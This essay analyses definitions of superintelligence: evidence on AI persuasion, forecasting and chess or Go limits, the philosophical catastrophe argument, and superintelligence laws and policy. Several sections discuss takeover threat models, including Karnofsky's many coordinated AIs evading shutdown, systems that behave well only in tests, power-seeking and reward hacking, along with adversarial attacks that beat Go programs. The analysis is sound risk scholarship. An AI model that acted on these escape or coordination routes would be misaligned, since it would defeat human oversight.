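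The tie may lend some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because it suggests that the best human arguers are hard to beat sentence for sentence. But someone using an AI to influence an election would have no reason to slow it down. A system that outperforms experts by writing faster still outperforms them, much as Bostrom's speed superintelligence would.

These three experiments don't test the prediction as worded, because participants changed their opinions about policies rather than acting, and agreeing with a proposal need not be against their interests. The fourth experiment did measure an action: after a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the average donation was 21 pence higher after a conversation with the AI and 7 pence higher after one with canvassers whose firm had raised money for the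 charity for years. Donating was against the participants' interests only in a narrow sense, since the sum was tiny and many were probably happy to give it. A proper test would measure choices that people would regard as bad for them, such as buying a product they don't need, but it would be hard to do that ethically with high stakes.

The results count against the reasoning behind the prediction, because people were not near the limit of persuasion in this setting. It is unclear how far this applies elsewhere, since the participants had chosen to take part and were talking to strangers by text. A friend, or a salesman in the same room, might be more persuasive.

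The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had disappeared too. To have lasting influence, an AI would probably have to keep talking to people, though nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

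### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. According to Hindustan Times, hundreds of entrants had forecast such things as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been aboard a particular ship. Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Astral Codex Ten reports that in July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning.

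The win is striking, but it doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Many of the questions were not about geopolitics, the entrants competed as individuals, and the humans were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Luck also plays a large part when a contest has few questions and many entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

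Metaculus also compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots, and this comparison fits the prediction better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores since 2024. Zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Period | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
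| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the latest round, the ten professionals finished ahead of the bot team by a margin that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). People did better individually, and four of the ten beat every bot. The choice of bots also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 would have scored −12.08. Metaculus scored the spring round on 297 questions about events in the first months of 2026, so the result doesn't depend on a few lucky guesses.

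A tie is consistent with the prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better, and also with AI passing the human level as it improves. Professionals already use AI for their research, so the comparison may partly be between AI and people helped by AI, a much stronger aid than the "simple automated tools" in the prediction.

Other evidence is less direct. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how well they would have done on newer questions.

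Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer. It says that AI has not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, but admits that the sample is small. It also says that Metaculus's professional forecasters have led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition. That fairly describes most rounds before 2026, but not the two since.

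Irreducible error can leave forecasters little room to improve. Suppose many events each have a 70% chance of happening. Forecasters are often scored by the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 60% every time averages 0.22. Someone who knows the true chance and says 70% averages 0.21, so a big improvement in knowledge hardly changes the score. No one can do better than 0.21 without learning more about the individual events.

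Better forecasting could be worth a lot of money. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 60 cents, a buyer who knows the true chance is 70% makes an average profit of 10 cents, or about 17%. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. When Astral Codex Ten asked whether he could multiply his money as much again, he said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest. The market limited his returns even though his AI could keep forecasting well.

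People differ a lot in forecasting skill, which suggests that it is possible to predict more than ordinary forecasters can. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't about as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Superforecasters might be close to the limit of what can be predicted, or AI might beat them by as much as they beat regular forecasters.

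Astral Codex Ten calls this the one prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor that it has not been able to refute decisively, and expects strong evidence within a year and a decisive answer within two. If AI forecasters level off near the best human forecasters, the case for a low ceiling becomes much stronger. If they keep improving at the recent rate, they will soon be well ahead. Either result would settle the question only for events a few months away, since nobody has been able to test competent AI forecasters over several years.

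### Handicaps in chess and weaknesses in Go

Chess measures more directly how far intelligence can make up for a lack of resources, because the stronger player can start with fewer pieces. Computer rating lists put the best programs roughly 750 points above the human world number one. With equal pieces, that gap would mean the human scores about one point in 76 games. The comparison is rough because those programs get their ratings by playing each other.

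In January 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. It gave him an extra pawn in two games, a rook for a knight in another, and several free opening moves in the last. Komodo won one game and drew three. In 2020 it started without a knight against another grandmaster, David Smerdon, and lost the match 5–1. By the usual count, a knight is worth about three of the 39 points of material that each side starts with, so a program that no human could beat on equal terms lost heavily after giving up about 8% of its material.

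Later programs went beyond that limit. Chess programs normally assume that the opponent will find the best reply, but a program that starts without a piece needs its opponent to make mistakes. Volunteers who develop another program, Leela Chess Zero, later trained versions of it to play from that position. Some of these, starting without a knight, have beaten grandmasters at fast chess. With more time, people make fewer mistakes and the extra piece counts for more. The value of a lead in skill therefore depends on the stronger side's experience of playing from behind and on how quickly the weaker side has to decide.

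No amount of skill would make up for every handicap. In chess, a lone king can't checkmate anyone, however badly the opponent plays. Real conflicts differ from chess in ways that could help or hurt an AI system. It might invent a new weapon or persuade people to change sides, but its opponents might also do things it had never seen in training.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found the weakness that Kellin Pelrine exploited in a Go program. They trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was playing at a superhuman level. Amateurs could easily beat the attacking program, because it had learned very little about Go beyond how to defeat KataGo.

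KataGo's developers then tried to remove the weakness by adding examples of the troublesome positions to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave and others tested that version and two other defences: repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. The defences stopped some of the old attacks, but new attackers trained against each defended program again won most of their games, including 91% against the updated KataGo. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the original one, in which the attacker lets the program surround a group of stones and then captures the surrounding stones.

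These results make it less likely that intelligence alone would remove every weakness, since each program remained far better than any human in ordinary games. However, the attackers could practise for as long as they liked against a fixed copy of their opponent, which people might not be able to do in a real conflict. An AI company can do this with its own model before releasing it, but people facing an escaped system that changed its methods after each defeat could not.

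### Low and high ceilings

The measured cases differ too much for a general rule about what intelligence can achieve.

| Task | Room above the best people |
|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | None, because a careful player can always draw |
| Forecasting the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead | Almost none |
| Forecasting events a few months ahead | Unclear, with a tie in 2026 |
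| Persuading strangers in text, at human length and speed | No sign of any so far |
| Persuading strangers in text, at an AI's normal length and speed | Clear, though the effect fades |
| Chess and Go | Large, but within limits on handicaps and with exploitable weaknesses |

The two ties are between people and current systems, and a better system may break them, so they do not show a ceiling in the way that the mathematics of chaos does. Chess programs were also once level with the best human players, but only for a few years.

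Even if there is a limit to how good an AI's answers can be, it need not limit how many the AI can produce. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for one that took an AI five minutes. For the price of the human forecast, a company could have 1,250 questions answered about equally well, and so base far more of its decisions on good forecasts. In persuasion, too, the AI's measured advantage came from the amount it could write. An organisation with such systems could gain a great deal of influence even if none of them had an insight that a clever person would miss.

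Much less is known about the tasks that would matter most in a conflict, such as planning a campaign over several years, running an organisation in secret or inventing a new kind of weapon. These depend on slow experiments and other people's reactions, as Amodei's list would suggest, and they have no equivalent of a chess rating. For now, claims that intelligence would bring either little or overwhelming power at these tasks are extrapolations from easier ones.

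## How capable a system must be for the catastrophe argument

The usual argument that superintelligence could end in catastrophe has three premises:

1. People will build a superintelligent AI system.
2. The system may have goals that conflict with human survival.
3. If it pursues those goals, people will be unable to stop it.

If all three premises are true, superintelligent AI might destroy humanity. But a definition that makes one premise easier to accept can make another harder to accept. If "superintelligent" means somewhat better than the systems of 2026, it is easy to believe that people will build such a system but much harder to believe that nobody could stop it. If it means omnipotent, the system would be impossible to stop but also impossible to build. The conclusion follows only if the word keeps the same meaning throughout the argument.

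### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through the catastrophe argument. They reconstruct the argument from two claims. The "singularity claim" is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The "orthogonality thesis", which Bostrom named, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

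Müller and Cannon accept both the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis but think they concern different kinds of intelligence. The singularity claim is about a greater degree of the general intelligence that people have. When Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, he means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. An agent could have a great deal of this skill without ever asking whether its end was worth pursuing.

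The argument might still work if both claims were about the same kind of intelligence, so Müller and Cannon try each kind in turn. If both claims are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the orthogonality thesis, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life, and a more intelligent being should be able to do the same. The draft chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* presents this as an argument about a maximally intelligent system, but the argument only requires a system that can reflect as well as people can.

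If both claims are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the system would be dangerous. Go programs already beat every human, but they are not dangerous because they compute only moves on the board. A dangerous program would have to notice that people could switch it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of program to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a program able to think like the general would not also question whether winning at Go matters.

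Müller and Cannon also consider two ways to repair the argument. One is to hold that no goal is better than any other, which would leave a superintelligence nothing to reflect on. But then people who warn of extinction could call it bad only by their own standards. The other is to suppose that a superintelligence might know what was right but lack any motivation to do it, which Müller and Cannon think would need a separate defence. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument from superintelligence to existential risk, though they say they could be wrong. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

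### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole catastrophe argument (*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, 2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since ethics is one of the domains in which it would surpass people, but he expects this reflection to leave those goals unchanged in nearly every case.

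Suppose a paperclip maximiser evaluates whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by its present goal, so it chooses whichever would lead to more paperclips, which is almost always to keep making them. Researchers call this tendency to protect one's final goal "goal integrity".

In exceptional cases, a paperclip maximiser would agree to change its goal. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offer to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser would accept, but only because accepting leads to more paperclips. Häggström defines an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve, so under his definition an AI can't change its goal and then fail to act on the new one.

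Müller and Cannon list thoughts that a superintelligent Go program seemingly could not have if the standard argument is right, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. Häggström replies that the program could consider any thought that people can, but that intelligence also involves rejecting false thoughts, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", the thought about promises is false, because keeping a promise makes no difference when everything else, including the number of wins, is equal.

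Müller and Cannon could answer that "better" has an objective meaning. Häggström points out that this would prevent a catastrophe only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls these three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute each of them. Häggström doubts that all three hold but admits that most of his reply fails if they do. He also admits that he partly assumes what he needs to prove when he gives the AI a stable final goal.

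Even an AI that obeyed an objective morality might not spare us. If morality requires maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence might have to turn all available matter, including people, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström therefore thinks uncertainty about morality lowers the risk of catastrophe without removing it. He estimates the risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%.

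It would be hard to defend the charge that the argument must change its meaning after this reply.

The line that Müller and Cannon find arbitrary has a fairly clear basis. Any good planner needs to know whether a program can win after someone switches it off, because that is a question about what will happen. It can plan without deciding whether winning matters, which is a question about what to want. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, add that generally intelligent people have threatened large parts of humanity without the kind of self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe.

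Häggström's agent has one fixed goal and knows exactly what it is, which may not be true of the systems that companies train. A system with several conflicting tendencies might well revise its goals on reflection, as people do. This is reassuring only if there is reason to expect the new goals to be better.

The catastrophe argument also needs a much weaker claim than the orthogonality thesis, which says that high intelligence is compatible with any goal. It requires only that the systems people actually build may have harmful goals. Bales and colleagues describe a system whose developers rewarded it for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. It learned to steer in circles and collect points instead of finishing the race. A system far below human level can end up pursuing something its developers never wanted, so the premise about goals doesn't depend on any particular definition of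 superintelligence. Only the premise that people couldn't stop the system requires great capability or power.

### Arguments that avoid the word

Some writers set out the danger without mentioning superintelligence. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group agreed to try.

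They avoid the term "superintelligence" because its definition includes abilities that a dangerous system might not need. They also think Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seems to assume something like a rational agent, and they want to cover systems that are nothing like one. For example, a virus can kill a large animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, without being more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense.

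Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might each make a system prepotent:

- doing science and engineering better than the world's top experts together
- copying itself and using up resources too quickly for people to intervene
- manipulating whole nations into giving up control of their resources

The evidence still falls far short of showing manipulation at this level. AI has outperformed expert persuaders in short text conversations, but the effects mostly faded. The other two abilities could require very different levels of intelligence. A system that outdid all the world's scientists would meet most definitions of superintelligence, but a system that replicated quickly might not meet any of them.

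Critch and Krueger think people would probably not survive an arbitrary prepotent system. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. A large, unstoppable change to any of these conditions could kill everyone as a side effect. They compare such a system to an arbitrary planet, where a person would almost certainly die. But developers don't pick systems at random, and Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how much effort people put into keeping the Earth habitable.

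"Prepotent" removes intelligence from the definition but puts unstoppability into it, much as Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of superintelligence does.

#### Carlsmith's conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes a system's capability from its power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) describes a system that outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, political strategy, engineering or persuasion. The system also makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that is reasonably accurate about the effects of gaining power over people. It need not outperform people in virtually every domain, or a large organisation in any.

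*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses closely related claims and adds that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. A system that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test.

Since Carlsmith's conditions are fairly modest, he has to argue for the steps from those conditions to catastrophe. He claims that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. The power-seeking then has to grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. Bales and colleagues report that he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%.

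This version of the argument most needs support for its claim that AI systems with some power would gain power over everyone. A system that outperforms the best strategist alive might take over a company and still lose to a government that saw what it was doing. But Carlsmith counts the power of all such systems together, so no single one has to defeat humanity.

#### Many human-level systems

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, lowers the requirement further. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argues that AIs able to do roughly what a person working remotely can do could defeat humanity by outnumbering us. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. According to estimates he takes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, a company that had just trained the first one could use the same hardware to run several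 hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and do research to make better use of it.

Karnofsky calls these systems human-level, but by DeepMind's standard the whole group might be a superintelligence. In a year, 300 million copies would do 300 million expert-years of work, 1,500 times what 20,000 experts do in a decade. Someone who says that AI could defeat us "without superintelligence" may therefore mean only that no single copy is superintelligent.

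Karnofsky's estimate depends heavily on the ratio of training costs to running costs. A model that reasons at length before each answer costs more to run, so there would be fewer copies. Even a hundredth of his estimate would be several million copies, more than the number of people any company employs.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do so, because he is asking only whether they would succeed. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the internet. The comparison leaves out that humans could reach the AIs, whose servers would at first be in buildings that people own. He accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects a large population of them to find somewhere safe from shutdown, for instance by recruiting human allies to rent property.

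He also doubts that competition among companies and governments would protect us, because if AIs everywhere sided with one another, it wouldn't matter who had built them. Such an alliance is possible, especially among copies of a single model, but several hundred million systems would have to plan a revolt without any of them revealing it. The argument depends on their coordination at least as much as on their numbers.

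Bales and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could gain power. It could have great ability, it could exist in great numbers, or people could hand power to it. For example, an army might put an AI in charge of its drones because the AI flies them well. The AI would then have far more power than it could have gained through its general intelligence.

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without authorisation, although nobody classed those agents as overwhelming. So a system can do harm beyond what its developers authorised long before it is superintelligent by most definitions. The intrusions don't show that such a system could survive a determined attempt to shut it down, or that it could defeat humanity.

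### Which ways of surviving remain

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "extremely powerful" they mean capable enough to threaten human survival, and they count near-extinction and a loss of all meaningful choice as failures to survive. They describe four ways one of the premises could be false. Scientists might be unable to build such systems, or humanity might ban them. If the systems exist, their goals might give them no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

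The more capable a system must be to count as superintelligence, the more likely scientists are to fail to build one. Nobody can build an omnipotent system, and an overwhelming one may prove too difficult, but scientists can probably build a somewhat better version of current AI.

A ban also has more time to take effect if the dangerous system is far beyond present ones. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents might persuade governments to agree on a ban, much as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But small accidents may persuade nobody, and accidents large enough to persuade governments are less likely to happen. People also tolerate great harm from useful technology, including roughly seven million deaths a year from air pollution.

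The more powerful superintelligence is defined to be, the fewer ways people have to survive it once it exists. A system with good goals would be safe at any level of power, and an indifferent one might be too if it didn't want the resources we depend on. States with conflicting goals often leave each other alone because each can hurt the other. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that this kind of deterrence requires roughly comparable power. It might therefore restrain a moderately superhuman system, but it would not restrain an overwhelmingly powerful one.

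Human oversight disappears soonest. Cappelen and colleagues argue that every safeguard passes through something fallible, such as a shutdown switch or a tired supervisor, and that small risks accumulate. If the chance of destruction is r in each year, the chance over n years is

1 − (1 − r)^n

With r at 0.1%, the formula gives about 63% over a thousand years. But it assumes a constant risk. If the annual risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its value each year, the total risk never exceeds 10%. Cappelen and colleagues expect new abilities to cause repeated periods of danger before safety catches up, which would prevent such a steady fall.

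Their argument shifts somewhat between stronger and weaker systems. They point out that millions of human-level systems might be enough when arguing that dangerous AI is likely, but they describe "arbitrarily powerful" systems that need arbitrarily reliable safeguards when arguing that oversight would fail. This is partly justified because they consider a period of a few thousand years, in which human-level systems could become vastly stronger. Over a few decades, they would need a separate argument that oversight of human-level systems would fail.

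### Three systems compared

Suppose an omnipotent system, an overwhelming one and an endpoint system each have a goal that conflicts with human survival. The endpoint system here is something like Amodei's "country of geniuses", with millions of fast copies, none individually beyond human understanding.

| Possible protection | Omnipotent system | Overwhelming system | Endpoint system |
|---|---|---|---|
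| Human resistance | Useless | Fails by definition | May succeed |
| Dependence on human infrastructure | None | May delay it | A serious weakness at first |
| Rival AI systems | Useless | May help if comparably strong | May help if they don't join it |
| Warning signs | Useful only before it exists | Useful mainly before it exists | Useful before and after |

Nobody needs to explain how an omnipotent system would get electricity or defeat an army. No rival system could stop it, because a system that a rival can stop isn't omnipotent.

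An overwhelming system might need people to run its infrastructure for years until machines could replace them, though the definition implies that people could not use this dependence to defeat it. The definition of an endpoint system doesn't guarantee this, so the obstacles that Swoboda and colleagues leave open, such as people refusing to sell it electricity and chips, could still stop it.

An overwhelming system is too strong for humanity, but not necessarily for another AI. Cappelen and colleagues accept rival AIs as a possible fifth way for humanity to survive. If systems with good goals and systems with bad ones bargain over resources, people might keep a share. If they fight, people might die, and the systems that developers have made safe might also be weaker than the others. Whether one system gains a decisive strategic advantage therefore matters even when every system could defeat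 humanity. For an endpoint system, rivals could include slightly older models that people already trust.

An overwhelming system would probably hide its intentions, so any useful warnings would have to come from weaker systems built before it. A system at the projected endpoint of current research is more likely to make a visible mistake and leave people time to respond. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because the situation could escalate very quickly, as revolutions can when scattered unrest turns into open fighting.

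### What a weaker definition gains and loses

People are more likely to build a system that meets a weaker definition, but it is harder to show that such a system would destroy humanity. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that people will build a system with harmful goals that is at least as capable as the endpoint system, including a 20% chance that they will build an overwhelming one. Suppose also that an overwhelming system would cause a catastrophe half the time, and a weaker one 5% of the time.

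| Strongest system with harmful goals | Chance that it exists | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Endpoint but not overwhelming | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Either | 60% | 20% | 12% |

If the argument covers only overwhelming systems, its second step is persuasive, but it leaves out the 2% that comes from weaker ones. Extending it to every system at endpoint level or above includes the full 12%, but anyone making that argument must justify a catastrophe rate of 20% by explaining how the weaker systems might overcome resistance and their dependence on people.

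Changing the definition of superintelligence partway through the calculation makes the estimated risk too high or too low. Someone who multiplies the 60% chance of at least an endpoint system by the 50% catastrophe rate for an overwhelming one gets a risk of 30%, two and a half times the correct figure of 12%. A sceptic who multiplies the 20% chance of an overwhelming system by the 20% catastrophe rate for the whole group gets 4%, a third of the correct figure.

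## What each definition implies for law and policy

A law on superintelligence has to define the term more precisely than people do in debate, because a company needs to know before it builds a system whether the law will apply. Officials and campaigners have set very different thresholds since 2025. The US government now uses the term for software as ordinary as a spam filter, while the best-known call for a ban covers only systems that would surpass everyone at nearly everything.

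### "Super Intelligence" as the official name for AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. The order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), leaves existing regulations and contracts as they are and can't change any statute.

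In the order reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, "Super Intelligence" for now has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in federal law. That definition, quoted in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It therefore includes film recommendation programs and satnavs.

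Trump's reasons for replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" have more to do with how the words sound than with any capability threshold. He told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. A White House fact sheet adds that the new name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today". The order thus applies the term to existing technology, while developers who define superintelligence as the endpoint of current research still place it in the future.

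Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition that reflects these capabilities and to say whether it should replace the existing one. No proposal had been widely reported by early December, but one may exist, because the order doesn't require it to be published. On 28 November Trump wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

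*What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, advises companies that the order changes very little for them at present. Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and doing so could change which products fall under existing AI laws. The double meaning could also cause problems in new laws. If Congress adopted the order's current definition and later banned "super intelligence" without redefining it, the ban would cover a satnav. If the SEC required every company to call its AI "super intelligence", investors could not tell from the phrase how capable a company's systems were.

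### The White House Accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its main commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee this work. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the companies also promise to stop their models from hacking into other systems.

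The commitments apply to "frontier models", the most advanced ones, so they can take effect without anyone deciding whether a model is superintelligent. The signatories want every company that trains and deploys such models to adopt the same controls. Arnold & Porter warn that courts may come to treat the controls as the normal standard of care, which could affect even companies that didn't sign. A regulator could also act against a signatory that broke its public promise, on the grounds that it had deceived people.

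According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), the companies have agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. The White House said they want the oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

### Proposals for a ban

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. They describe superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". As with Bostrom's definition, it is unclear whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone together.

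A few weeks earlier, US senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, at least match people at most cognitive tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could get around human control. A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to do all of this. Matching people at most tasks is roughly what other writers require of AGI, so the autonomy and self-modification conditions narrow the definition most.

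The bill would apply to the developer of any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the system meets this definition of superintelligence. The developer would have to submit the system to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, or pay at least $1 million for each day it broke the rules. Officials would use the definition to judge how close AI had come to superintelligence.

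Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an outright ban on superintelligence in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would apply to AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. This definition is unusually broad because meeting either criterion is enough. A system that could only design viruses might be covered because it could destroy humanity, even without being generally intelligent.

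Sanders and Casar's bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. If the wording covers anything able to deceive, the ban would apply to systems that already exist, because poker programs bluff and chatbots have deceived people in experiments. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.

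### Thresholds of computing power and revenue

Some laws avoid the word "superintelligence" and use quantities regulators can count. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two figures.

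Engineers often estimate the training computation C of a standard language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which puts it above the European threshold and below the Californian one. With a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the figure is 1.2 × 10^26, which exceeds both.

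A company can calculate how many operations it will use to train a model before it starts, and a regulator can check the figure against records of the chips used. No test of general intelligence offers either advantage. But the number of operations measures what went into a model and is a poor guide to what the model can do. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10^27 operations to train today. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a company could train an equally capable system with less than 10^26 operations in a little over two years and with less than 10^25 in a little over four. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the thresholds to cover such systems, and each reduction would also cover more companies and more harmless models.

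The revenue threshold has a different gap. It spares small companies the heaviest paperwork, but a company can build something dangerous without having any customers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes the founders of Safe Superintelligence Inc., who say the company has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Such a company could raise billions from investors, earn almost nothing and stay below the threshold until it had built the kind of system the law was meant to regulate.

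### One system under each text

Suppose a company builds a system that beats top experts at 95% of cognitive tasks, fails at the rest and runs as a million copies.

| Text | Would it cover the system? | Who could check? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Yes, along with all other AI | Anyone |
| White House Accord | Yes, as a frontier model, if the company takes part | An outside auditor working with the company |
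| Statement on Superintelligence | Unclear | Nobody is named |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The testing duty applies above 10^26 operations, but it counts as superintelligence only if it is also autonomous and might escape control by altering itself | Department of Energy |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Probably, at least through the precursor characteristics | The new AI department |
| EU AI Act | Yes, above 10^25 operations | The European Commission's AI Office |
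| California and New York | Yes, above 10^26 operations, with the strictest duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | State officials |

The Statement's definition is the hardest to apply, because people could reasonably disagree about whether 95% of tasks is "essentially all". The percentage also depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. A system that fails five tasks out of 100 scores 95%, but if the tester splits each of those five into four smaller tasks and the system fails them all, it passes 95 out of 115, or about 83%. This ambiguity matters less in a campaign than in a statute, since the signatories want to persuade governments to act and can leave the details to them.

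Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, whether a system counts as a superintelligence depends on which tasks it fails. A system that can't read old handwriting may still qualify, but one that loses track of any project longer than a day doesn't, because it can't work autonomously for long. Two systems with the same 95% success rate could therefore be classified differently, which seems right for a law about losing control of AI.

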